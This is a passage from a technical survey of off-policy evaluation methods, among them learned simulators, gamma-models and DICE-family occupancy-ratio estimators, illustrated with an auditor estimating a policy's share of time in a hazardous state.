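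Pavse and Hanna tested grouping on four simulated robot tasks, using a DICE estimator to fit the ratios. They chose the features by hand. For a walking robot with 29 state variables, for example, they kept only the two position coordinates. All four groupings gave lower errors than the full state for a given amount of data, even though they met the reward condition but not the other two. The comparison used the best settings for each method, which Pavse and Hanna could identify only because they knew the true answer. They also note that the other two conditions are hard to check in practice. An auditor can at least repeat the estimate with a finer grouping and see whether the result changes.

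### Learned simulators

A learned dynamics model, also called a world model, replaces the table of counts with a function fitted to the logged transitions. It predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, usually as a probability distribution. To estimate an occupancy, the auditor draws a starting state, picks an action with the target policy, draws the next state from the model, and repeats the last two steps until the run ends. The estimate is the discounted share of steps spent in hazard across many simulated runs.

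Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, found that the form of the model matters a good deal. The standard model predicts all state variables at once and treats their errors as independent. Their autoregressive model predicts one variable at a time, each conditional on the ones before it, so it can represent joints that move together. They used both models to rank a set of policies on nine simulated control tasks, then compared the rankings with the true ones. On a humanoid with 67 state variables, the rank correlation was 0.90 for the autoregressive model and 0.35 for the standard one.

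Across the nine tasks, the new model had the highest median rank correlation of the methods tested. The median was −0.11 for the DICE estimator and −0.17 for importance sampling. FQE came closer to the new model and outperformed it on a task of turning an object with a finger, 0.94 to 0.57. These tasks suit a simulator because their physics is deterministic and the recorded state is complete.

The error of a simulator has an exact expression, which Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, use to analyse comparisons between policies:

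J(π) − Ĵ(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ d(s,a) e(s,a).

The error in Ĵ, the simulated total reward, depends on the one-step errors e(s,a) weighted by d, the target policy's true occupancy. Each e(s,a) is the real reward minus the predicted one, plus γ times the difference in expected later reward between the real and the simulated next state. The simulator therefore has to be accurate where the target policy would go, and the logs may contain little data there.

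Suppose a simulator of the three-state machine is correct except that a fast action moves the machine from degraded to hazard 40% of the time instead of 50%. The simulated hazard occupancy is then 7.1% instead of 8.7% for the target policy, and 0.59% instead of 0.74% for the behaviour policy. An auditor who tested the simulator against the logs would see only the behaviour policy's discrepancy of 0.15 percentage points and could easily dismiss it, although the estimate for the target policy is off by 1.6 percentage points.

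Errors also compound, because each prediction starts from the previous one. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the error in total reward that grows with the square of the horizon for small one-step errors in the predicted state, but only linearly for errors in the reward model. Design choices can limit these errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, substantially reduced the largest errors in all 18 test settings.

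### Good rankings from inaccurate simulators

If a simulator underestimates every policy's total reward by the same amount, it still ranks the policies perfectly. Ariq and Ahmad tested how well simulation ranks policies, using 45 policies on each of two simulated walking and running tasks, over 500 steps. The simulator put about 98% of the pairs in the right order on one task and 90% on the other. The policy it ranked first was also much closer to the true best than the one FQE picked. On the walking task, however, the true total rewards ranged from 24 to 171, while the simulated ones ranged only from 25 to 137. A correct ranking might be enough for a firm choosing between candidates, but an auditor who has to report the share of time spent in hazard also needs accurate values.

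The ranking is also less reliable for policies trained inside the simulator. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for another 500 steps in the fixed simulator, and their real total reward fell by 22 points on one task and 29 on the other. Simulated reward did not rise on average, so the usual explanation, that training exploits places where the simulator overestimates reward, does not fully account for the loss. A simulator is a poor choice for auditing policies trained in it.

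Errors can also make tasks look easier than they are, which is unsafe. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three robot control policies in the real world and in two simulators that generate video, both of which tended to have this error. The comparison is small, with five real trials per task and policy.

### Sampling future states directly

A generative model can sample a future state directly instead of simulating each step. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) describes one called a γ-model. Given a state and action, it samples the state where a run would end if it stopped with probability 1−γ after each step. Its samples therefore follow the discounted occupancy of the states after the start, and the share of samples in a hazardous region estimates the discounted share of time spent there.

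The training method resembles FQE, but it learns a distribution over future states instead of a single expected reward. For each logged transition, the training target is the observed next state with probability 1−γ. Otherwise, the target is a state sampled from the current model, given that next state and an action chosen by the target policy. Training needs only single transitions, which can come from any policy as long as they cover the actions the target policy would take.

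With γ = 0.99, a one-step simulator has to run for 299 steps to cover 95% of the discount weight, while a γ-model needs one pass. But because the γ-model learns partly from its own samples, errors build up during training instead of during simulation. Janner and colleagues show how to compromise between the two by chaining predictions from a γ-model with a shorter horizon. By their formula, a model with γ = 0.9 needs 29 steps to cover the same weight. Their predictions were accurate on tasks with a small or moderate number of variables, and they left larger tasks to future work.

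Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Difference Flows* that earlier models of this kind struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps. Their model uses flow matching, which trains a network to move random noise gradually towards a realistic sample. For states beyond the next one, the training target is the previous version's direction of movement partway through this process, rather than one of its finished samples, which makes training less noisy. They evaluated fixed policies at an effective horizon of 100 steps, using ten million transitions collected by a different policy. For each measure, the table compares their main method with the better of two older kinds of generative model. The measures are the distance between sampled and true future states and the squared error in expected total reward, and lower is better for both.

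| Task family | Distance, older | Distance, flow | Squared error, older | Squared error, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a maze | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1,257 | 9 |
| Walker | 24.5 | 11.9 | 2,458 | 28 |
| Cheetah | 24.0 | 10.6 | 1,284 | 135 |
| Quadruped | 60.3 | 14.5 | 1,156 | 142 |

The distances matter more for an occupancy audit, and they only halved on the two middle tasks. The data also came from a policy designed to explore widely, unlike most operational logs.

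In *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting*, Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for sampling by replacing the gradual movement with a single pass, and obtained competitive results. They fitted the occupancy of the policies that produced the data, as a step towards training a better policy. An auditor would therefore have to substitute the target policy's actions in the training target. They also note the limitation that none of these models shows when the policy would reach a sampled state.

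### When to prefer a simulator

With few states and actions, there is no need to choose between a simulator and an occupancy ratio, because Yin and Wang's estimator is in effect a simulator built from counts and also yields the ratio. For larger systems, the choice often depends mainly on how many policies must be evaluated. A step-by-step simulator can be reused for every candidate policy, as Zhang and colleagues stress in comparing theirs with FQE, while an occupancy ratio or a γ-model normally has to be fitted again for each one.

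A simulator also suits questions about whole runs. It can estimate the chance that a machine enters hazard within ten steps, or how long it stays there, without adding a marker to the state. Engineers who know part of the physics can build that part into the simulator and use the logs only for the rest.

Using a ratio makes the most sense when the next state is hard to predict, as with camera images or a patient's full medical record. The ratio method weights each logged record by one number and averages outcomes that really happened, while a simulator has to reproduce everything the policy reacts to. A simulator will also generate plausible runs through regions where it has no data, with no sign that they are guesses.

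## Learning the occupancy ratio from balance equations

An auditor can also fit the occupancy ratio directly, without estimating transition probabilities. The correct weights make the logged transitions satisfy the target policy's balance equation, so the auditor searches for weights that do this. Most such methods belong to the DICE (distribution correction estimation) family, which learns the ratio from one-step transitions.

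### The balance identity

Let X be a logged state-action pair, and let X⁺ be the pair that would follow it under the target policy. X⁺ combines the logged next state with an action drawn from the target policy there. The balance equation, in which occupancy equals starts plus discounted arrivals, holds for pairs as well as for states. Multiplying both sides by a number f(s,a) and summing over all pairs gives

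E_target[f(X)] = (1−γ) E_start[f(X)] + γ E_target[f(X⁺)].

E_target is an average under the target policy's occupancy. E_start is an average over the starting states, with the target policy choosing the first action. Writing the averages under the target policy as logged averages weighted by the occupancy ratio w, and moving the last term to the left, gives

E_logs[w(X){f(X) − γf(X⁺)}] = (1−γ) E_start[f(X)].

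This identity holds for every test function f. The auditor can estimate both sides from logged transitions, a sample of starting states and the target policy's action probabilities. If γ is below 1 and every pair occurs in the logs, the occupancy ratio is the only w that satisfies the identity for all f.

In the three-state machine, let f be 1 in hazard and 0 elsewhere. No run starts in hazard, so the right-hand side is 0 and the two terms on the left must cancel. Hazard makes up 0.74% of the logs and has a ratio of 11.8, so one term is 0.74% × 11.8 ≈ 8.7%. The machine enters hazard only when a fast action in degraded goes wrong. Those transitions make up 0.82% of the logs and also have a weight of 11.8, so the other term is 0.9 × 0.82% × 11.8 ≈ 8.7%.

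Suppose the auditor had corrected only for the actions, giving every fast action a weight of 4. The discounted arrivals in hazard would then be 0.9 × 0.82% × 4 = 2.95%, but the weighted share of time there would still be 0.74%. These figures should match, so the hazard test rejects the weights. The same test does not reject unweighted logs, because the behaviour policy's arrivals in hazard match its time there. A test function that marks fast actions in normal does reject them, because those actions make up 18% of the logs, while the target policy's action probabilities would require 73%. Since incorrect weights can pass one test, a method has to check many test functions at once.

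It helps to have a symbol for the violation:

Δ(w,f) = E_logs[w(X){f(X) − γf(X⁺)}] − (1−γ) E_start[f(X)].

### Double sampling and the critic

A natural loss is the sum of the squared violations at all points. But each violation is an average over random transitions, so squaring the value from each transition and then averaging does not generally give the squared violation.

Suppose a candidate function h is 0.9 for a fast action in degraded, 2 in hazard and 0 in normal. For a fast action in degraded, the difference h(X) − γh(X⁺) is −0.9 if the action goes wrong and +0.9 if it does not. The average difference is 0, so its square is 0. Squaring the difference for each logged record before averaging gives 0.81 instead. This excess of 0.81 is γ² times the variance of h at the next pair.

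Jiang and Xie compare this with ordinary regression, where label noise also inflates the squared error, but by the same amount for every candidate, so it does not change which one has the lowest loss. Here the inflation depends on h, so the naive loss favours functions that vary little between possible next states, even if they are wrong.

Two independent next states for the same pair would solve the problem. The product of the two differences would then be 0.81 or −0.81 with equal probability, which averages to 0. The need for two draws is called the double-sampling problem. A simulator can supply the second draw, but logs with continuous states almost never contain the same pair twice.

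A critic avoids the bias that comes from squaring an error estimated from a single next state. For any number e, ½e² is the largest value of c·e − ½c² over all c, reached at c = e. The critic is a function that supplies c for each pair, and it is trained to maximise this expression. The random next state enters only through the product c·e, which is linear in e, so a single logged next state gives an unbiased estimate. In the example, the product averages to 0 because c is fixed before the outcome is known. The best choice is therefore c = 0, which gives the correct loss of 0.

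This works only if the critic cannot memorise individual records. A critic that takes the value −0.9 on records that went wrong and +0.9 on the others restores the naive loss. The method must now also solve a min–max problem, in which one function minimises an objective that another maximises.

### A min–max loss for the state ratio

Liu and colleagues used a critic to learn the ratio for states. They write the ratio for a pair as w(s) times the action ratio ρ, and they use test functions of the state alone. The identity becomes

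E_logs[w(S){f(S) − γρf(S′)}] = (1−γ) E_start[f(S)],

where S is the logged state and S′ the logged next state. In their derivation, each violation is an average over the records that lead to a given next state. Squaring it directly would take two records that arrive at the same state, so double sampling appears here in the reverse direction. They instead choose the w that minimises the largest squared violation over a class of critics.

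When the critic class is defined by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, the maximum has a formula and needs no training. For long-run averages, the largest squared violation is an average over pairs of logged records. Each pair contributes the product of the two records' violations times the similarity of their next states. Records with similar next states take the place of the repeated visits that continuous data lack.

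In a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, the method was almost as accurate as running the target policy. Its error fell as the logged runs grew longer, while the error of trajectory weighting grew. The main limitation is that the loss contains the action ratio ρ, so the method needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and large values of ρ make training noisy.

### DualDICE

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed the action ratio from the loss. Their derivation starts from a simple minimisation. If a pair has frequency p in the logs and occupancy d under the target policy, the expression ½px² − dx is smallest at x = d/p, which is the occupancy ratio. Summing over all pairs gives the loss

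½E_logs[x(X)²] − E_target[x(X)].

The auditor cannot compute the second term, because it averages over the unknown occupancy. Nachum and colleagues therefore change variables. They express x through another function ν:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(X⁺) | s,a].

For γ below 1, every bounded x corresponds to exactly one such ν. By the balance identity, the target policy's average of ν(X) − γν(X⁺) is (1−γ)E_start[ν(X)]. The loss becomes

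½E_logs[(ν(X) − γE[ν(X⁺)|X])²] − (1−γ)E_start[ν(X)],

which no longer involves the unknown occupancy. The expression inside the square is called the Bellman residual of ν, here with zero reward. Since the change of variables only relabels the candidates, the minimum is still at x = d/p. The Bellman residual of the best ν is therefore the occupancy ratio.

The square contains an average over next states, so the method needs a critic, ζ. The final problem is

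min over ν, max over ζ: Δ(ζ,ν) − ½E_logs[ζ(X)²].

For any ν, the best ζ equals the residual, so at the solution ζ is the occupancy ratio, and the auditor uses its values as weights. The function ν acts as the test function. The behaviour policy appears in neither the objective nor the solution, so the logs may come from several unknown policies.

Nachum and colleagues also replaced the square with other convex penalties. The penalty (2/3)|x|^(3/2), for which the ratio is the square root of the residual, worked best in their tests. On a small taxi task that they solved exactly, DualDICE was about as accurate as an earlier method that uses action ratios. With neural networks on a simulated robot arm called Reacher, DualDICE gave good estimates, while the earlier method was too unstable to learn anything.

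The weakness of DualDICE is that ν can be very large. At the solution, ν(s,a) is the discounted sum of the occupancy ratios that the target policy would collect starting from (s,a). In the three-state machine, the ratios average 1 over the logs, but ν at the start of a run averages about 73 with γ = 0.9 and about 760 with γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the sum diverges, so DualDICE cannot estimate long-run averages.

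### Minimax weight learning

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, reached the balance identity from a different starting point. They asked what the weights must satisfy for the weighted average reward to be right. The condition is

E_logs[w(X)·r] = (1−γ) E_start[Q(X)],

where r is the logged reward and Q the target policy's expected future reward. For any pair, the expected reward equals Q(X) minus γ times the average of Q(X⁺). Substituting this for r gives the balance identity with f = Q. For a single reward function, then, one test function is enough, if it is the true Q.

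Since nobody knows Q, minimax weight learning uses a class of critics that should contain it:

min over w, max over f: Δ(w,f)².

Like DualDICE, the method does not need the behaviour policy. But it has no penalty on the critic f, and doubling f doubles the violation, so the critic class has to be bounded in some other way.

The computation is easy when the ratio and the critic are both linear in the same K features φ. Writing w = φᵀα and requiring zero violation for every critic gives K linear equations in K unknowns:

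E_logs[{φ(X) − γφ(X⁺)}φ(X)ᵀ] α = (1−γ) E_start[φ(X)].

The estimated reward then matches that of LSTDQ, an older method that fits a linear Q. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the equations give the same estimate as counting transitions. Uehara and colleagues prove that in this case the method reaches the best possible accuracy in large samples, while the version for state ratios does not. Yin and Wang also improved on the work of Xie and colleagues by tracking actions as well as states.

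### GenDICE and GradientDICE

When γ = 1, the right-hand side of the balance identity is zero, so if w satisfies the identity, any multiple of w does too, including zero. Even when γ is below 1, the data only weakly determine the scale of w. With f = 1 everywhere, the violation is (1−γ)(E_logs[w] − 1). If γ is 0.99 and all the weights are 10% too large, the violation is only 0.001.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *GenDICE*, addressed this by adding a penalty on the scale. Their objective measures the divergence between the two sides of the balance equation and adds ½λ(E_logs[w] − 1)². A penalty of this kind normally enforces a constraint exactly only as λ goes to infinity. Here any positive λ is enough, because the true ratio makes both terms zero at once. With the chi-squared divergence, which they recommend, the problem in the notation used here is

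min over w ≥ 0, max over f: Δ(w,f) − ¼E_logs[w(X)f(X)²] + ½λ(E_logs[w(X)] − 1)².

The last term is also the square of an average, so they add a single trainable number as its critic. They keep the weights positive by squaring the output of the network that represents w.

Training ended in a trivial solution without the scale penalty. With the penalty, GenDICE was stable for discount factors from 0.95 to 1, and values of λ between 0.1 and 5 gave similar results. The method can also need less data than counting. On a random graph of 100 web pages, the transition table has 10,000 entries, while the ratio has 100 values. Even with 20,000 logged moves, GenDICE estimated the long-run visit shares more accurately than a model built from the counts.

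*GradientDICE* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) identified a contradiction in this design. The proof that GenDICE finds the true ratio requires positive weights. Squaring the network's output keeps the weights positive, but the objective may then no longer be convex in the network's parameters, even with a separate parameter for every pair. Gradient training is therefore not guaranteed to reach the solution.

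The counterexample has one state, two actions, and identical target and logging policies, so the true ratio is 1 for both actions. If both parameters are zero, the weights are also zero, and for suitable values of the critics all gradients vanish, so training that starts there never changes them. But even a tiny disturbance pushes the parameters away from this point, so the example disproves the guarantee without showing that GenDICE usually fails.

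GradientDICE replaces the divergence with a squared difference between the two sides of the balance equation, divided by the log frequency. The critic's penalty then no longer involves w:

min over w, max over f: Δ(w,f) − ½E_logs[f(X)²] + ½λ(E_logs[w(X)] − 1)².

The true ratio is the only solution to this objective, whether or not the weights are positive. When w and f are linear in their parameters, the objective is convex in one and concave in the other, and Zhang, Liu and Whiteson proved that training converges. For γ = 1, the proof requires an extra penalty on the size of the parameters, which biases the answer slightly. The proof does not cover neural networks, and individual weights can come out negative.

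The GradientDICE paper compared GradientDICE, GenDICE and DualDICE on a chain of 13 states with six discount factors. GradientDICE ended with a lower error than GenDICE in four of the six cases with a table of weights and in five of six with linear functions, and it trained more steadily in every case. DualDICE was the most accurate at γ = 0.1 but became unstable as γ grew. On Reacher with neural networks, GradientDICE and GenDICE ended with similar errors, so the theoretical fix mainly made training smoother.

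### One linear program behind all of them

Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, showed that these methods are variants of a single optimisation problem. Consider maximising the average reward Σ d(s,a)r(s,a) over all d that satisfy the balance equation. Only the target policy's occupancy satisfies it, so there is nothing to choose, and the maximum is the average reward of the target policy. Writing the problem this way is useful because a linear program has a standard companion form, its Lagrangian, which attaches a price to each constraint. With d written as w times the log frequency, the Lagrangian is

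max over w, min over Q: E_logs[w(X)·r] − Δ(w,Q).

The Lagrange multipliers on the balance equations are the values of the function Q that FQE estimates. The critic in minimax weight learning and the function ν in DualDICE, with its sign reversed, are also multipliers on these equations.

The Lagrangian is linear in w and linear in Q, which makes it hard to train. Yang and colleagues list five possible changes: penalise large values of Q, penalise large values of w, leave out the reward, require w to be positive, or require it to average 1. Minimax weight learning only leaves out the reward. DualDICE also penalises w. GradientDICE leaves out the reward, penalises Q and makes w average 1, and GenDICE additionally requires positive weights. (GenDICE also multiplies its penalty by w, a detail that this classification ignores.)

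After training, the auditor can compute the average reward from Q at the starting states, from the weighted rewards, or from a formula that combines the two. The table shows which of these estimates remain correct with unlimited data and unrestricted functions.

| Penalty | Reward in the objective | Answer from Q | Answer from w | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Q, w unrestricted | Yes | Unbiased | Biased | Unbiased |
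| On Q, w positive | Yes | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| On Q | No | Biased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| On w | Yes or no | Biased | Unbiased | Unbiased |

A penalty on w does not change the weights, because only one set of weights satisfies the balance equation. A penalty on Q loosens the balance equation by an amount that depends on the penalty's slope at the solution. That slope is zero if the objective omits the reward, because Q is then zero at the solution, but including the reward makes the slope nonzero and shifts the weights. In the three-state machine with a reward of 1 in hazard, adding only a penalty of ½Q² would change the hazard occupancy given by the weights from 8.7% to 77%.

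Yang and colleagues tested these choices on a small grid, on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and on Reacher, using logs from two behaviour policies for each task. The answer from w was consistently the most accurate. The answer from Q was much worse, and it failed to converge in the same training time when they multiplied the rewards by 10 or 100 or added a constant. The combined answer would be correct if either part were, but both parts had errors, and the combined answer varied more than the answer from w.

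Penalising w worked better than penalising Q, and including the reward made little difference. Dropping either the positivity or the averaging requirement on w made training less stable and the estimates less accurate, even for γ below 1. Yang and colleagues recommend penalising w, including the reward, and keeping both requirements, a combination that no earlier method had used.

This conflicts with the reasoning behind GradientDICE, which dropped positivity to guarantee convergence. That guarantee covers only linear functions, so the experiments are the better guide for neural networks. The experiments are still limited evidence for an occupancy audit. They used small simulated tasks and measured the error in average reward, which can be low even if the weights are wrong in hazardous states that are rarely visited.

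Yang and colleagues also tried eliminating w from the problem, which leaves a plain minimisation over Q. This makes training easier but brings back the double-sampling bias. It reduced the variance on the grid and improved the estimates on Cartpole, but did worse on Reacher, where the actions are continuous. They suggest it only for tasks with discrete actions and little randomness in the transitions, where the bias is small.

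### What the two function classes must contain

Uehara and colleagues prove that the error in the average reward is at most the largest violation of the balance equations over the critic class, provided that the true Q is in that class or is a weighted average of its members. This violation can be small only if the ratio class contains the true ratio or an adequate substitute. Both conditions are forms of realizability. FQE requires only one function class, but that class must satisfy completeness as well as realizability.

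The substitute may describe the occupancy poorly. Uehara and colleagues point out that a constant weight can pass if the critic class contains only the true Q. In the three-state machine with a reward of 1 in hazard, giving every record a weight of 11.8 produces the correct hazard occupancy of 8.7%, but it also produces a normal occupancy of 1,074%.

An auditor who wants to reuse one ratio for many questions therefore needs a critic class that contains the Q for each question. For the share of time spent in a given state, Q is the expected discounted number of future visits to that state. Liu and colleagues show that if the critic class contains this function and its negative for every state, the largest violation bounds the error in every state's occupancy. To bound the error in the ratio itself, the class must contain each of these functions divided by its state's frequency in the logs.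 For hazard, this multiplies the function by 136, so a critic limited to moderate values can miss large errors in the ratio for rare states.

A small violation is little evidence that the ratio is accurate if both classes lack the same distinction. If the features merge the normal and degraded states, the linear equations have an exact solution with no violation for any critic in the class, but that solution gives the same wrong hazard occupancy, 2.9%, as counting transitions between the merged states. The error would be detectable with a critic that could distinguish degraded from normal, because the machine is in the degraded state 8% of the time in the weighted logs, but the discounted arrivals there come to 32%.

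Larger function classes reduce this risk but create others. Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error of DualDICE by the sum of three terms. The first measures how badly the function classes fit, the second measures how far training stops from the optimum, and the third falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of logged records. Larger classes reduce the first term but usually make the second harder to control. They also increase the constant in the third, because a flexible critic can fit chance patterns in the logs. The bound assumes coverage and a bounded occupancy ratio.

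### Why training is unstable

Ordinary training minimises a fixed loss. In a min–max problem, updating one function changes the loss for the other, and the two can circle the solution without reaching it. A simple example is minimising w·f over a number w while maximising it over a number f, where the solution is w = f = 0. If both numbers take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step and is 145 times larger after 1,000 steps. Subtracting ½f² from the objective makes the same steps converge, shrinking the distance by about 5% per step on average. The penalties in DualDICE and GradientDICE have this effect. Minimax weight learning has no such penalty in its basic form. With neural networks, the objective is no longer convex or concave in the parameters, and the penalties do not guarantee convergence.

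Rare records with large weights add noise to training. In the three-state machine, fast actions in hazard have a ratio of 47. They make up 0.15% of the logs but account for 45% of the average squared weight, which DualDICE penalises. If each training step uses a random batch of 128 records, only about one batch in six contains any of them. Most steps therefore update the weights without these records, and a few make a large correction.

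The loss curve is also a poor guide to progress because, unlike in ordinary regression, the loss depends on the current critic. It may fall because the weights have improved or because the critic has stopped detecting their errors. These difficulties have motivated estimators that need no critic.

The table compares the methods. All use logged transitions and the target policy's action probabilities, and when γ is below 1 they also need a sample of starting states.

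| Method | Further inputs | Objective | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-ratio loss of Liu and colleagues | Behaviour policy's action probabilities | Minimise the largest squared violation, with w(s) times the action ratio as the weight | Noisy when action ratios are large; needs a single known or estimated behaviour policy |
| DualDICE | None | min over ν, max over ζ: Δ(ζ,ν) − ½E_logs[ζ²] | Unstable as γ approaches 1; unusable for long-run averages |
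| Minimax weight learning | None | min over w, max over f: Δ(w,f)² | No penalty to stabilise training; the critic class must be bounded |
| GenDICE | None | min over w ≥ 0, max over f: Δ(w,f) − ¼E_logs[wf²] + ½λ(E_logs[w] − 1)² | No guarantee that training converges, even with one parameter per pair |
| GradientDICE | None | min over w, max over f: Δ(w,f) − ½E_logs[f²] + ½λ(E_logs[w] − 1)² | Convergence proved only for linear functions; weights can be negative |
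| Regularised Lagrangian, as Yang and colleagues recommend | Rewards | max over w ≥ 0 with average 1, min over Q: E_logs[wr] − Δ(w,Q) − penalty on w | Absence of bias proved only for unrestricted functions; tested on three small tasks |

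## Estimators that need no critic

The DICE methods are hard to train mainly because they fit two functions against each other. SR-DICE, AVG-DICE and FORE estimate the occupancy ratio without a critic, but each has its own difficulty. SR-DICE must predict future state features, AVG-DICE depends on products of action ratios, and FORE needs a class of functions that contains the true ratio.

### SR-DICE: predict future features, then solve for the ratio

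Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*, start from the loss behind DualDICE,

½E_logs[x(X)²] − E_target[x(X)],

which is smallest when x is the occupancy ratio. They treat x as a made-up reward. Its average under the target policy is 1−γ times the total discounted x that the policy collects from the start, and FQE could estimate that total. But x changes at every training step, and each change would require running FQE again.

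Successor features avoid the repetition. Let φ(s,a) be a list of features of a state-action pair. Let ψ(s,a) be the discounted sum of those features that the target policy would collect from that pair onward. If x is a weighted sum of the features, x = αᵀφ, then the discounted sum of x is αᵀψ, with the same weights α. Since ψ does not depend on α, the auditor learns it once. The loss becomes

½E_logs[(αᵀφ(X))²] − (1−γ)E_start[αᵀψ(X)],

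a quadratic in α with the solution

α = (1−γ) (E_logs[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E_start[ψ].

SR-DICE has three stages. The first trains a network to compress each state-action pair and reconstruct it, which yields the features φ. The second trains another network to predict ψ, using labels like those in FQE. Each label is the features of the logged pair plus γ times the prediction of ψ at the next state and an action from the target policy. A frozen copy of the network makes that prediction, which stabilizes training. The last stage solves for α, and αᵀφ is the estimated ratio.

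Suppose each feature in the three-state machine marks one state. An exact ψ then contains the expected discounted number of hazard visits from the start, 0.87, and the formula gives the correct ratio of 11.8.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that SR-DICE finds the least-squares fit to the true ratio among weighted sums of the features if ψ is exact and the logs cover the target policy. The remaining errors come from the first two stages. If the features merge the normal and degraded states, an exact ψ would still give a ratio of 11.8 for hazard. But if the second network also takes only the merged state as input, the ratio is 3.9, the same error that counting transitions between merged states produces.

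The second stage can also fail in the same ways as FQE, because it is essentially FQE with features in place of rewards. If ψ is a linear function of φ, fitted until its equations hold, SR-DICE gives the same weights as linear minimax weight learning. Any advantage over that method therefore comes from using a more flexible network for ψ.

Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that SR-DICE gives the same average reward as a simpler method, which fits the reward as a weighted sum of φ and applies those weights to ψ. They conclude that there is little reason to use SR-DICE to estimate a single reward. It is useful for estimating the ratio, and in their tests its ratios were generally more accurate than those of DualDICE and GradientDICE. Because the two methods give the same average reward, an audit could add the hazard marker g to the features, so that the estimated share of time in hazard depends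 only on how well the second network predicts future hazard visits. The ratios need care because the last stage does not force them to be positive or to average 1.

### AVG-DICE: regress on products of action ratios

A state's occupancy ratio is related to the average trajectory weight of the logged runs that pass through it, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill showed for single steps. Che, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *AVG-DICE*, estimate this average directly. For a log of n records from K runs, their estimate for state s is

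c(s) = (n/K)(1−γ) × the average of γ^t ρ_0ρ_1…ρ_{t−1} over all logged visits to s,

where t is the step of the visit and each ρ is the action ratio at an earlier step. The factor n/K is the average length of a run.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, weight every record by c(S) and average some function g(S) over the log. A state with many visits appears many times in this average, but its c(s) has the number of visits in the denominator, so the two cancel. What remains is

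(1−γ) (1/K) Σ_runs Σ_t γ^t ρ_0…ρ_{t−1} g(S_t).

This is step-by-step trajectory weighting, so AVG-DICE is unbiased for the same reason, and it has exactly the same variance.

Of the 1,000 invented machine runs, 12 were in hazard at step 2, each after two fast actions, so each has a product of 16. Trajectory weighting estimates the share in hazard at step 2 as 12 × 16/1,000 = 19.2%, compared with 15.4% from counting transitions and a true value of 16%. AVG-DICE, applied to the first three steps, gives c(hazard) = 3 × 0.1 × 0.81 × 16 = 3.9. Hazard makes up 0.4% of the records, so its weighted share is 1.56%, which is exactly the discounted contribution of step 2, 0.1 × 0.81 × 19.2%.

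The horizon problem therefore returns. Che and colleagues suggest that discounting controls the variance, but it does so only if γ² times the second moment of the one-step action ratio is below 1. For the three-state machine the product is 2.6, so later steps add more and more noise. If the target policy took the fast action 25% of the time instead of 80%, the product would be 0.82, and later steps would add less and less noise.

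With continuous states, the auditor cannot average over repeated visits, so AVG-DICE fits a function f(s) to the products by least squares:

min over f: E_logs[½(f(S_t) − γ^t ρ_0…ρ_{t−1})²] + ½λ₁‖θ‖² + ½λ₂((n/K)(1−γ)E_logs[f(S)] − 1)².

Here θ stands for the parameters of f, and (n/K)(1−γ)f(s) is the estimated ratio. The second term discourages large parameters, and the third pulls the average weight towards 1. This last penalty is appropriate only if little of the discount weight falls after the end of the runs. With γ = 0.9, for example, runs of three steps contain only 27% of the discount weight.

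Che and colleagues prove that, for linear functions, training converges to the least-squares fit to the true ratio with the same penalties. The proof holds in the limit of unlimited data and does not establish how much data is enough. Regression can reduce the noise by sharing information between similar states. But for a linear f without penalties, the least-squares equations force the weighted average of every feature to match its trajectory-weighted average, so if one of the features marks the hazard, regression does not reduce the variance of the hazard estimate.

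The method performed well in tests on simulated control tasks, most of them with γ = 0.95 and runs of 100 steps. For continuous actions, the behaviour policy had twice the target policy's variance. Even with a single action variable, the squared terms would grow by about 4% a step after discounting, so the accuracy probably comes more from smoothing and penalties than from the unbiased average. Che and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to the discount factor and to very long runs, and they recommend retuning it for each discount factor. They chose their settings by comparing estimates with the true answer, which an auditor does not have.

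AVG-DICE needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities and complete runs from the first step. It corrects only the distribution of states, and its published formula for average reward weights each logged reward by the state ratio alone, which is wrong when the reward depends on the action. In the three-state machine, the formula would put the target policy's reward from fast work at 0.18 per step instead of 0.73, even with exact state ratios. An auditor can correct this by multiplying each weight by the action ratio for the current step.

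### Why FQE can fail when its class contains the answer

When FQE stores a separate value for every state-action pair, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This guarantee can fail when FQE uses a restricted class of functions, because the fitting step can increase the error.

In the paper that introduces FORE, van der Laan and Kallus adapt a seven-state example from a 1995 construction by Leemon Baird. Six interchangeable states are called upper, and the seventh is called lower. Every run starts in an upper state, and γ is 0.95. Under the target policy, the system moves from upper to lower with probability 0.95 and stays in lower with probability 0.8. Otherwise, it goes to a random upper state. The lower state makes up 5% of the logs, but the target policy spends 79% of its time there.

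FQE fits a single number β, with value 0.1β in each upper state and β in the lower one. The rewards are such that β = 1 is exactly right, so the class is realizable. Suppose the current guess is too high by δ. The labels are then too high by 0.95 × (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1)δ = 0.907δ in the upper states and by 0.95 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1)δ = 0.779δ in the lower one. No function in the class has errors in these proportions, because changing β affects the upper states only a tenth as much as the lower one. The least-squares compromise has an error in β of

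(0.95 × 0.1 × 0.907 + 0.05 × 1 × 0.779) / (0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 1²) × δ = 2.103δ.

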